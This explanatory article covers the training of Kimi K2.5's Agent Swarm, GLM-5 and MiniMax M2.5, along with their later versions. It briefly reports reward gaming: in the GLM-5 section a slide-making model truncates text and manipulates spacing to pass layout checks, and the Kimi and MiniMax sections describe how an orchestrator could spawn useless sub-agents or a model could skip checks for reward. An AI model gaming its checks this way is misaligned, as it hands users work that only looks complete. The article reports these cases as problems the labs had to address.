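One copy of the model, the orchestrator, manages the task. Besides the usual search, browsing and coding tools, it has one tool that creates a sub-agent with a name and a written description of its role, and another that gives that sub-agent a job. Sub-agents can run at the same time, each with its own context window. Each sends back a single message when it finishes, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read all the pages that the sub-agents read. The orchestrator then assigns more work or writes the final answer.

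In one demonstration, K2.5 received 32 video files containing 24 hours of gameplay from *Black Myth: Wukong* and had to build a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator created 32 sub-agents, one for each file, to extract still frames and write down what happened. It then read their notes, created nine more sub-agents to cut short clips, and built the page.

Moonshot AI said in its launch post that K2.5 does this without predefined sub-agents or workflows. In the demonstration, however, the orchestrator's reasoning refers to a file with instructions to use parallel sub-agents for large videos, so the decision to divide the work this way came at least partly from those instructions.

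### Training the orchestrator

Moonshot used reinforcement learning to teach the orchestrator when to delegate. During this training, it froze the sub-agents' parameters and updated only the orchestrator's.

Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator, mainly because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit or blame for a result. Suppose ten sub-agents look up facts and the final answer is wrong. One of them may have misread a page, or all ten may have done well and the orchestrator may have combined their findings badly. The final answer gets the same score in either case, so training every agent on that score would reward some bad work and punish some good work. Moonshot AI also found training only the orchestrator more stable. It started with small sub-agents to save computation and later switched to larger ones. The drawback is that the sub-agents don't learn how to work in a team,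 such as how to write a useful report for the orchestrator.

The practice tasks included broad web searches, questions with several lines of reasoning, and large batches of documents or downloads. Moonshot made them hard for a single agent to finish within its step limit but didn't tell the model to delegate. It scored each attempt with a reward made up of three parts:

total reward = λ₁ × parallel reward + λ₂ × finish reward + performance reward

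The performance reward measures how well the orchestrator completed the whole task. Training on this reward alone often leads to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself and never explores whether delegating would work better. The parallel reward prevents this by rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents.

The orchestrator can earn that credit by creating lots of sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The finish reward counters this by giving credit for the subtasks that sub-agents complete, though a sub-agent can still complete a pointless subtask.

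The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra rewards count. Moonshot gradually reduced both to zero during training, so by the end only task performance was rewarded. The average number of sub-agents working at once kept rising as training went on, which suggests that delegation helped with the tasks themselves.

Other labs would find this hard to check. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that Moonshot hasn't published the full details of the algorithm.

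### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also limited how long each attempt could take. It measured the length in critical steps, which count only the work that the user has to wait for:

critical steps = Σₜ (main agent's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest sub-agent in stage t)

Σₜ sums over all stages of the task. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and then waits for any sub-agents it has started.

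Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which take 8, 12 and 10 steps. The stage takes 1 + 12 = 13 critical steps. One agent doing the same work in sequence would need 1 + 8 + 12 + 10 = 31.

A fourth sub-agent that takes 9 steps would leave the total at 13, so it would help only if it improved the answer. Splitting the 12-step job into two 6-step jobs would reduce the total to 11, because the slowest sub-agent would then take 10 steps. Under this limit, an orchestrator does better by dividing the work evenly than by just creating more sub-agents.

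### How much the swarm helped

The clearest gain came on WideSearch, a test in which an agent fills in a large table with facts from the web. Agent Swarm raised K2.5's item-level F1 score from 72.8 to 79.0 percent. This score combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of required entries it found.

Moonshot also says that the swarm reached a given F1 score up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. It was 3 times as fast at reaching 30 percent and 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70 percent. In its technical report, Moonshot calls this a saving in execution time, but in its launch post it described the same range as a reduction in critical steps. The time saved may differ from the reduction in steps, because loading one slow web page can take longer than several quick searches.

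Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6 percent with one agent and 78.4 percent with the swarm on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Most of that gain came from avoiding a full context window, since the single agent automatically failed any question that overflowed it. When Moonshot AI let the single agent delete its history and continue, it scored 74.9 percent, 3.5 points below the swarm. The largest remaining gain, from 41.6 to 58.3 percent, came on an in-house test that Moonshot had designed to favor parallel work.

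### What critical steps leave out

Counting critical steps leaves out most of the computation. In the example above, the three sub-agents still take 30 steps between them, all of which cost money. Moonshot did not publish the swarm's total token use or cost. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take only 15 steps, but each sub-agent could take 100. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from doing more work rather than from organizing it better.

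Dividing a task can also create extra work. *SquidAgent* (2026) notes that sub-agents may have to rediscover things the orchestrator already knows. In the system described in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), the main recurring overhead is that every sub-agent rereads the same shared documents. Caching, which stores the processed text for reuse, can reduce that overhead considerably.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that running eight attempts in parallel on BrowseComp with a small GLM model cost eight times as much as running one. The wait for all eight to finish was only about 70 percent longer, because the slowest of eight attempts usually takes longer than a typical one. Each agent attempted the whole question, so a swarm that divides the work should cost less.

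Parallel work helps little when each step depends on the one before. A programmer debugging code, for example, often has to see the result of one test before choosing the next. It also helps little when one part of the job is much longer than the rest. If the three sub-agents in the example took 28, 1 and 1 steps, the swarm would need 29 critical steps instead of 31. *EffGen* (2026), which deals with small models, likewise recommends parallel agents mainly for subtasks of similar length.

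*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, compared ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but other models saved at least as much time with fewer. K2.5 came ninth in average accuracy and did poorly on wide search, where Moonshot had reported its clearest gain.

The setup differed from Moonshot's in ways that probably hurt K2.5. Gao and colleagues hid part of each task from the orchestrator, barred it from using tools itself, and made it choose sub-agents from a shared pool of other models, whereas K2.5 had trained with sub-agents from its own family. Even so, the result suggests that K2.5's skill at delegating doesn't transfer easily to a different set of sub-agents.

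### Moonshot's later models

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). K2.6 raised Agent Swarm's limits from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. A programming model, Kimi K2.7-Code, followed before the next full generation.

That generation, Kimi K3, came out in July. According to the Kimi blog, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 2.7 times as many as K2.5, and a context window of 1 million tokens. It uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report, gives the number of active parameters as 104 billion, more than three times as many as in K2.5. Moonshot also trained K3's vision encoder from scratch instead of starting from SigLIP.

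The newest model as of early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on October 23. The Kimi blog describes it as K3 with much more computation used in the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The weights were on Hugging Face by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

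## GLM-5: cheaper attention over long texts and training for long coding tasks

Zhipu tested GLM-5 anonymously on OpenRouter, as Pony Alpha, to get feedback that the company's name couldn't influence. In a preliminary count in Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5*, 25 percent of users guessed that the model was Claude Sonnet 5, 20 percent that it came from DeepSeek, and 10 percent that it was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The remaining 45 percent correctly guessed GLM-5.

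The test was only partly blind, because the model called itself GLM in reply to certain prompts, according to Hugging Face. The way it split text into tokens also suggested a GLM model. On February 8, four days before Zhipu confirmed the model's identity, the blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) compared the tokens used by different models. Pony Alpha used nine tokens for the digits 123456789012345, which matched only GLM-4. It used seven tokens for a string of three emoji, where GLM-4 would use nine, and the post took this as a sign of a newer GLM model.

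### Size and training data

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, compared with 355 billion and 32 billion in GLM-4.5. Zhipu raised the number of experts from 160 to 256 but reduced the layers to 80. The experts sit on different chips, which have to exchange data at each layer, so fewer layers means less time spent on communication.

The training data grew from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens, according to the *GLM-5* model card. About 27 trillion went into general training that favored code and reasoning early on. Zhipu then trained the model on increasingly long texts: 1 trillion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at about 200,000. For programming, Zhipu combined reports of software problems with the code changes that fixed them and other relevant files from the same project. This data totaled about 160 billion tokens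 after filtering.

GLM-5 also uses a small extra component to draft several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all at once. On a private set of prompts, with drafts of the same length, GLM-5 accepted an average of 2.76 tokens per check, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### How sparse attention works

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token use information from earlier ones. To process the word "it", for example, the model may need to find the noun that "it" refers to. The model compares the current token with every earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix in information from the earlier tokens. This happens in every layer, and each layer of GLM-5 makes 64 separate sets of comparisons.

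A text of L tokens requires about L²/2 comparisons per set, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. The longest sequence in GLM-5's training, at 202,752 tokens, requires about 20.6 billion per set.

GLM-5 avoids most of this work with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small component called the lightning indexer first scores every earlier token for relevance. The main attention mechanism then uses only the k highest-scoring tokens (k = 2,048), so its work grows with L × k instead of L².

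At the end of a 202,752-token text, 2,048 tokens are about 1 percent of those the model could attend to. Yet Zhipu says that sparse attention reduces attention computation by a factor of only 1.5 to 2 for long texts. The main reason is that the indexer must score every earlier token before it can rule any out. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong et al., 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and Zhipu, points out that the indexer therefore still does work that grows with the square of the text's length, and repeats it in every layer.

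Given the dimensions Zhipu published, the indexer needs about one-eighth as many multiplications per pair of tokens as full attention does, and it can use faster, less precise arithmetic. If only multiplications mattered, the saving would be about six- or sevenfold.

In practice the indexer takes up much more of the time. Bai and colleagues timed a 30-billion-parameter model with the same kind of attention, which took 19.5 seconds to read 200,000 tokens. The time fell to 13.7 seconds when they removed half of the indexers and let those layers reuse another layer's selection, and to 10.7 seconds when they removed three-quarters. Both results imply that the full set of indexers took a little under 12 seconds, or about 60 percent of the total. The share may differ in GLM-5, whose other parts are much larger. But *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) also concludes that on long enough texts the indexer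 can take longer than the attention step it serves.

### Whether sparse attention loses anything

Zhipu trained GLM-5 with full attention, then converted it to sparse attention. During a 1,000-step warm-up on about 2.8 billion tokens, the indexer learned to give high scores to the tokens that full attention weighted most heavily. Zhipu then trained the model with sparse attention on another 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for its own conversion.

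Zhipu compared the two versions on four tests with texts of 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Finding planted facts, several questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding planted facts, several answers to one question | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several passages) | 66.3 | 63.0 |

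The sparse version did better on two tests and worse on HotpotQA. Its gains may have come from the extra training during the conversion. The loss is small, but HotpotQA is the test that most requires the model to connect distant parts of a text.

Zhipu tried two other ways to reduce the computation attention requires, using an older 9-billion-parameter model. With a sliding window, each token attends only to tokens within a fixed distance before it, such as 4,096 tokens. Linear attention replaces the list of earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In both cases, half of the layers kept full attention. The table shows how scores on RULER, a test of long-text skills, changed after further training.

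| Method | Change at 64,000 tokens | Change at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window in every other layer | −19.41 | −30.35 |
| Sliding window in layers chosen by a search | −1.63 | −5.69 |
| Linear attention (Gated DeltaNet) | −8.59 | −11.28 |
| Linear attention (Zhipu's simplified version) | −3.59 | −8.25 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | +1.72 | −0.35 |

Sparse attention did best by a wide margin, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Zhipu tested sparse attention on a different, newer model, GLM-4.7-Flash. It also trained the other methods on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, half the length tested in the last column.

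From these results Zhipu concluded that sparse attention is "lossless by construction" and can be used in every layer "with no quality degradation". The indexer does have an advantage over a sliding window, which drops old tokens, and a running summary, which compresses them, because it can still select any token, however old.

But "lossless" is too strong, because tokens that the indexer leaves out contribute nothing to the attention step in that layer. When Zhipu added sparse attention to GLM-4.7-Flash and trained only the indexer, the RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.21 to 71.35. Training the whole model then recovered almost all of the loss, though the HotpotQA results suggest that sparse attention may still lower scores noticeably on some tasks.

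Although GLM-5 can read long texts with less computation, Zhipu found that accuracy dropped substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens. For web searches, Zhipu therefore kept only the five most recent tool results in the context, which raised GLM-5's score on BrowseComp from 55.3 to 62.0 percent. The best-scoring setup also deleted the whole history of tool calls whenever the context passed 32,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the window.

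### Fine-tuning and the first round of reinforcement learning

After the conversion, Zhipu fine-tuned GLM-5 on examples of conversation, reasoning and agent work. Some of the agent examples contained mistakes. Zhipu kept these examples but didn't train the model to imitate the mistaken steps, so that it would learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

Three rounds of reinforcement learning followed, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and finally on general conversation. The reasoning round covered mathematics, science, programming and problems that require tools. Zhipu chose problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, including American ones, could solve. GLM-5 made 32 attempts at each problem.

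This kind of training uses two programs, one that generates the attempts quickly and one that updates the parameters. Even with identical parameters, the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities, for instance because they round numbers differently. Training then adjusts the model on the basis of probabilities that don't match the ones that produced the text, which can make it unstable. Zhipu measures the mismatch for each token and filters out the worst cases:

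ρ = token's probability in the training program ÷ its probability in the generating program

weight = ρ if ½ ≤ ρ ≤ 2, and 0 otherwise

If a token has a probability of 30 percent in the training program and 25 percent in the generating program, the ratio is 1.2, and the update gives the token a weight of 1.2. If the probabilities are 30 and 10 percent, the ratio is 3, and the update excludes the token.

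Sparse attention made the mismatch worse. The fast routines for finding the 2,048 highest scores didn't always pick the same tokens from the same text, so the two programs could use different tokens. With those routines, the model's performance collapsed after a few steps. Zhipu switched to a slightly slower routine that always gives the same result, and stopped updating the indexer during reinforcement learning.

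### Why long tasks leave chips idle

For the agent round, Zhipu built more than 10,000 programming environments from real software issues in nine programming languages, each with tests that could check the model's changes automatically. It also created thousands of command-line tasks, and search questions based on more than 2 million web pages.

Automatic scoring can reward the wrong thing. When Zhipu trained a model to make presentation slides as web-page code, the model learned to satisfy the layout rules by cutting off text that didn't fit and manipulating the spacing. Zhipu had to change the software that displayed the slides to close these loopholes.

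Agent tasks also vary greatly in length. In ordinary, synchronous reinforcement learning, the model finishes a whole batch of attempts before its parameters change. If 31 of 32 attempts take ten minutes and one takes an hour, the chips that handled the short attempts are idle for 50 minutes, and the update is delayed too.

Zhipu avoided this by running generation and training on separate groups of chips. The first group keeps producing attempts, more than 1,000 at a time if necessary. Once enough have finished, the second group uses them to update the model, without waiting for the slow ones. After a set number of updates, it sends the new parameters to the first group. Zhipu says this greatly improved efficiency but gives no figure for the time saved.

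The drawback is that the training data can be stale. The model may be updated several times while an agent works on a long task, so one attempt can contain steps from several versions. The method assumes that the attempts show how the current model behaves. If they come from an older version, an update may strengthen or weaken choices that the current model would rarely make.

An exact correction would require the probabilities from every old version, and Zhipu would have to store many copies of a very large model to calculate them. Instead, it records each token's probability when the model generates it, and compares that with the probability under the current model:

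r = token's probability now ÷ its probability when generated

weight = r if 1 − ε₁ < r < 1 + ε₂, and 0 otherwise

The two limits, ε₁ and ε₂, set how much a token's probability may have changed before the update excludes it. If both were 0.2, a token whose probability had risen from 50 to 55 percent would have a ratio of 1.1 and be included, while one that had risen from 50 to 70 percent would have a ratio of 1.4 and be excluded. Zhipu's version excludes every token outside the limits, whereas PPO, the more common form of clipping, excludes one only when the update would push its probability further in the direction it has already moved.

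This reduces the error but does not remove it, because tokens inside the limits can still come from an older version. The model learns nothing from tokens outside the limits. Zhipu accepts some bias to avoid keeping the old versions. It also discards an attempt if the oldest version involved is too many updates behind, or if the attempt failed because the test environment crashed.

A smaller source of error came from converting tokens to text and back. The same text can split into tokens in more than one way, so a training program that receives only the text may assign rewards to tokens the model never generated. Zhipu avoids this by passing the original tokens to the training program.

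### Learning from its own earlier versions

The last round of reinforcement learning covered general conversation. Zhipu scored answers for correctness, for empathy and natural style, and for how well they suited the task. It also used human-written answers as examples of style, because training only on a model's own writing tends to produce wordy, formulaic text.

Training a model for one goal after another can erode what it learned earlier. For example, practicing friendly conversation may make it worse at mathematics. Zhipu therefore used distillation as the final training step, with copies of GLM-5 saved at the ends of earlier stages as the teachers.

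GLM-5 writes its own answers to problems from the earlier stages, and the matching teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. The training signal is:

advantage = log(teacher's probability ÷ current model's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60 percent and the current model gives it 30 percent, the advantage is about 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's probability is lower, the advantage is negative and training makes the token less likely. Since every token gets its own score, the model needs only one attempt per problem instead of 32. Zhipu published no scores from before and after this step, so it is hard to tell how much ability the model had lost or how much it regained.

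### What Zhipu says about Chinese chips

Zhipu says that GLM-5 runs on Chinese chips but has not said that it trained the model on them. The difference matters under US chip restrictions because training a model of this size without the best Nvidia chips is much harder than running it.

In the technical report, Zhipu lists seven Chinese platforms: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. The report's detailed example covers running the finished model on a Huawei Atlas 800T A3. To fit GLM-5 onto one machine, Zhipu stored each of the experts' parameters in 4 bits and each parameter of the standard attention blocks in 8. It also rewrote the indexer and the sparse attention routine for Huawei's processors. Zhipu says this halves the cost of running GLM-5 on long texts, but it doesn't identify the foreign chips in its comparison.

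The company's February 12 statement on Weibo was just as specific, describing "deep inference adaptation" to these platforms, as translated in gmt8press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026). Inference means running a model after training.

Some articles nevertheless say that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips. Digital Applied mentions these reports but notes that Zhipu hasn't confirmed what hardware it used. The reports may confuse GLM-5 with GLM-Image, a smaller model that Zhipu said in January 2026 it had trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

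Zhipu says in the technical report that some of the routines that caused the collapse during reinforcement learning were written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. This suggests that Zhipu used Nvidia chips for at least part of the training, but doesn't prove it, because some Chinese chips can run adapted CUDA code.

### Zhipu's later models

GLM-5.1, released in April, has the same architecture as GLM-5. SemiAnalysis found that the two models' configuration files were identical except for a software version number, so any improvement must have come from training.

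GLM-5.2 followed in June and reduced the indexer's computation by sharing one indexer among every four sparse-attention layers, according to the model card cited in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). Bai and colleagues had already found that 70 to 100 percent of the tokens chosen by neighboring layers are the same. In their preliminary tests, removing half of GLM-5's indexers made the model about 1.2 times as fast with little change in its scores. GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the top three worldwide on a major benchmark, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*.

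Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, an update for programming, long tasks and cybersecurity, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). It also tested a model anonymously again that month. The free model, called Ox Alpha, reached the top of OpenRouter's charts before the company confirmed that it was a new GLM. Researchers had again identified it before the confirmation, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*.

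The newest model as of early December 2026 is GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released to subscribers of its coding service on November 23. It can read images and has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). It is also Zhipu's first flagship to use a Loop Transformer, which runs a group of layers several times with the same parameters (Luo, 2026, *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, "Zhipu releases GLM-5.4, aiming at AI coding in the broad sense"). This lets the model do more computation per token without using more memory for parameters. Zhipu says that GLM-5.4 performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

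Zhipu also told users that the model is prone to very long reasoning, which it defended on the grounds that the model keeps checking and correcting itself as it reasons. The API opened on December 2 at the previous model's prices, according to ITHome's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) ("GLM-5.4 API opens on Zhipu's platform at the previous model's price"). A task still costs more if the model writes more tokens.

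Zhipu had held the API back until it completed a safety assessment, and said it also planned to release the weights. Its management expected to release the next flagship, GLM-5.5, in December with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the current base model, according to Lü (2026) in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* ("GLM-5.4 goes live, new 3-trillion-parameter model may follow next month").

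## MiniMax M2.5: a model with few active parameters, trained on many work environments

Early press reports pointed to a MiniMax model called M2.2. The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, said it would focus on parallel programming. On February 12, MiniMax released M2.5 instead. It is unclear whether the company renamed M2.2 or dropped it.

M2.5 was the third M2-series model in three and a half months, after M2 in late October 2025 and M2.1. It has the same architecture as M2, according to the machine-learning blogger mlabonne, and a MiniMax engineer said it was trained for about two months. Any improvement over M2 therefore came from further training, most of it reinforcement learning.

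### Small experts and full attention

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's technical report from May, gives the exact size as 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active. MiniMax chose many small experts over a few large ones after comparing two test models, each with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. One had 32 experts and used 2 per token, while the other had 128 smaller experts and used 8. The model with smaller experts scored higher on a mathematics test (24.1 versus 19.6) and a programming test (32.5 versus 29.7). The two models were nearly equal in general knowledge.

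Unlike Zhipu, MiniMax kept full attention in every layer. An earlier MiniMax model had used linear attention in most layers and seemed to do just as well on standard tests, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at questions that require several linked steps. For M2, MiniMax also tried sliding windows in some layers. This made no difference on RULER at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens one RULER score fell from 90 to 72. Zhipu's sliding-window tests had a similar result.

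### Where the environments came from

In reinforcement learning for agents, each task needs an environment, meaning the files and programs the agent works with and a way to score the result. MiniMax said at the launch that it had turned most of its own tasks and workspaces into environments and had hundreds of thousands of them. A day later, MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) put the number of harnesses and environments at "over a hundred thousand". Neither figure shows how many came from the company's own work.

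Much of the coding material came from public projects on GitHub, where MiniMax collected pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. It kept those that the projects had accepted and that came with suitable tests. For each one, an AI agent set up a container, a self-contained copy of the software needed to run the project. If the pull request fixed a bug, the model got the faulty code and had to make the failing tests pass without causing others to fail.

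MiniMax could make several tasks from one pull request, for example by adding more bugs or by asking for a new test that would have caught the original bug. Command-line tasks came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. MiniMax rewrote the questions as tasks with automatic tests, removed hints such as file paths, and favored the versions that models solved least often.

Other tasks need different scoring. When a model builds an app from scratch, a second agent starts the app, clicks its buttons and judges its appearance. For spreadsheets, a program recalculates the formulas and compares the cells with a reference file. MiniMax used these checks to decide which attempts to keep as training examples. It generated many of the office tasks with AI, starting from public lists of occupations, so the company's own work may be a fairly small part of the total. The technical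 report covers the whole M2 series, so M2.5's mix may have been different.

### How Forge separates the agent from the training

MiniMax noticed that its models' scores varied a lot between harnesses. It built a training system, Forge, that can train one model in many harnesses.

During training, the agent runs in its usual harness and sends each request to a gateway, much as it would to any company's API. The gateway passes the request to the model and returns the reply. A separate store collects the requests, replies and results. The training engine reads from this store, updates the model, and sends the new parameters to the program that generates the replies.

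Forge requires only the text that goes into and out of the model, so the harness can summarize its history or start sub-agents without any changes to the training engine. MiniMax connected hundreds of types of harness this way, including one for OpenCode. At the launch, the company presented M2.5's score in OpenCode as evidence that the model could work in unfamiliar harnesses, but the model had probably already encountered that one in training.

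MiniMax also trained M2.5 with harnesses that delete old text to free up space in the context window. A model trained only on complete histories can do worse when a harness deletes part of the history.

Like Zhipu, MiniMax had to handle attempts that lasted from seconds to hours. If the training engine used attempts as soon as they finished, it would get mostly short, easy tasks at first and hard ones later, which makes training unstable. If it used them strictly in order, one slow attempt would hold up all the others.

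Forge compromises by using a moving window. With 1,000 attempts in the queue and a window of 300, the engine can use any finished attempt among the first 300. It can't use the 301st, even if finished, until it has used the attempt at the front of the queue and the window moves forward. A very slow attempt can still cause a delay.

Forge also processes text shared between requests only once. An agent usually sends its whole history with every request, so successive requests begin with the same text. If an agent makes 50 requests, starting at 1,000 tokens and growing by 1,000 each time, the requests total 1.275 million tokens, but Forge has to process only 50,000. MiniMax first reported that this method made training about 40 times as fast. In its May report, the company wrote "up to" 40 times, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

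### CISPO and ordinary clipping

The training engine updates the model with CISPO, an algorithm MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Like Zhipu's method for GLM-5, CISPO corrects for changes in the model since it generated an attempt. It uses the same ratio r, a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was generated. PPO ignores a token from a good attempt once r rises above 1 + ε, and a token from a bad attempt once r falls below 1 − ε.

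MiniMax found that this removed some important tokens, such as "Wait" and "However", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. These words were rare in the model's output, so even a small rise in their probability produced a large ratio. MiniMax updated the model 16 times on each batch, and these words tended to stop contributing to training after the first update.

CISPO keeps every token and limits only its weight. Training maximizes J:

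J = E[ (1 ÷ Σᵢ|oᵢ|) × Σᵢ Σₜ sg(r̂ᵢₜ) × Âᵢₜ × log πᵢₜ ]

r̂ᵢₜ = clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)

The index i numbers the attempts at one question, and t numbers the tokens within an attempt. |oᵢ| is the length of attempt i, and πᵢₜ is the token's current probability. Âᵢₜ is the advantage, which in the M1 version measures how much better the attempt scored than the others on the same question. "Clip" replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit, and "sg" (stop gradient) means training treats the weight as a fixed number. E is the average over all questions.

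Suppose "Wait" had a probability of 2 percent when the model wrote it and has 5 percent now, so r is 2.5, and the upper limit is 1.2. If the attempt was good, PPO and Zhipu's method would both exclude the token. With CISPO, the model still learns from it, but with a weight of 1.2 instead of 2.5. This introduces a slight bias, which MiniMax accepts. In practice, the company sets no lower limit.

MiniMax tested CISPO by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The model needed half as many training steps with CISPO as with DAPO, a rival algorithm from ByteDance, to reach the same score on a competition test. This comparison covers only one model and one test, but *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites an outside study from 2025, by Khatri and colleagues, in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms of its kind.

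### Rewards for good steps and for speed

One attempt can include thousands of actions, and a single score at the end gives little information about which of them helped. MiniMax therefore combined three rewards at each step:

reward = α × process reward + β × speed reward + performance reward

The process reward penalizes errors such as mixing languages or writing a tool request in the wrong format, and favors well-structured reasoning. Each action gets credit only for rewards from that point on, so an error at step 5 doesn't reduce the credit for step 40.

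The speed reward depends on how long the attempt took compared with a reference time. An agent that opens three files at once gets a larger reward than an agent that opens them one at a time. Moonshot had a similar aim when it limited Kimi K2.5's critical steps, but MiniMax measures actual time, including the wait for slow tools. But that time also depends on things the agent can't control, such as a busy server. Too large a speed reward could also teach a model to skip useful checks. MiniMax doesn't give the values of α and β.

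MiniMax reported that M2.5 completed SWE-bench Verified 37 percent faster than M2.1. The average time per task fell from 31.3 to 22.8 minutes, a 27 percent reduction, which means M2.5 could finish 37 percent more tasks in the same time.

Token use fell by only 5 percent, from 3.72 million to 3.52 million per task, so most of the time saved came from something else. MiniMax credits parallel tool use and faster text generation, among other things. It published no comparison with a model trained without the speed reward, so the reward's contribution is unknown.

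### Whether M2.5 costs one dollar an hour

MiniMax advertised that M2.5 costs $1 an hour to run continuously at 100 tokens per second, or $0.30 at 50. The faster version costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens, and the slower one costs half as much.

At 100 tokens per second, the model writes 360,000 tokens an hour, which cost $0.86. The remaining $0.14 pays for about 450,000 input tokens.

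A coding agent uses far more input than that. In MiniMax's own test, the model used 3.52 million tokens per task in 22.8 minutes. It could have generated at most about 137,000 tokens in that time, so at least 96 percent were input. At that rate, an agent uses about 9.3 million tokens an hour. That costs about $2.80 if nearly all of them are input at the full price, or about $3.50 if the model generates output the whole time.

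Caching reduces the cost. If nine-tenths of the input came from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the hour would cost between about $0.50 and $1.40. One dollar is therefore plausible for an agent that makes good use of caching, but much too low for one that doesn't.

MiniMax also said that four copies of M2.5 could run for a year for $10,000. That is roughly right if each copy costs $0.30 an hour, but at $1 an hour the total would be about $35,000.

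### M2.5's work inside MiniMax

MiniMax said at the launch that M2.5 was completing 30 percent of the company's tasks on its own, in departments including research, sales, human resources and finance. It also said that M2.5 had generated 80 percent of newly committed code, meaning new code saved to the company's projects.

Both figures are hard to interpret. MiniMax didn't define a task, so a one-line email might count as much as a week of research. It also didn't say how often employees had to check or redo the work. The code figure doesn't show how much of the code employees later rewrote, or how much time M2.5 saved them. These details matter because, according to mlabonne, early testers at the coding platform OpenHands found M2.5 strong but occasionally sloppy, for example sending code to the wrong branch of a project.

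Outsiders can't repeat the training to check MiniMax's account of it. The European Open Source AI Index found M2.5's weights online but no training data or training code.

### MiniMax's later models

MiniMax released M2.7 on March 18, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*. The weights were closed at first, as VentureBeat's *New MiniMax M2.7 proprietary AI model is self-evolving* reported, but the company later published them.

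MiniMax called M2.7 its first model to participate deeply in its own development. The model read training logs, looked for the causes of problems, and changed code and settings, while researchers made the main decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 did 30 to 50 percent of the reinforcement learning team's daily work on these experiments, a figure as hard to interpret as the ones for M2.5. In a more specific test, M2.7 revised a programming harness over 100 rounds without help and raised its score on the company's internal tests by 30 percent.

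M3 followed on June 1, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*. It has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and can process images and video. MiniMax replaced full attention with its own sparse attention method. MiniMax says that at a context length of 1 million tokens, M3 needs one-twentieth as much computation per token as the previous generation.

MiniMax released its newest model, M4, on December 3. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, with 66 billion active, almost seven times M2.5's active count. MiniMax still uses CISPO for reinforcement learning, which took 20 percent as much computation as M4's pre-training. M4 keeps most of the stored data about earlier tokens on solid-state drives to save scarce chip memory. MiniMax also adapted the model to Chinese chips, including Huawei's. The company plans to publish the weights a few weeks after the release, according to 爱范儿's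 *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) ("New king MiniMax M4 strikes! 3T, who said Chinese models had fallen behind?").

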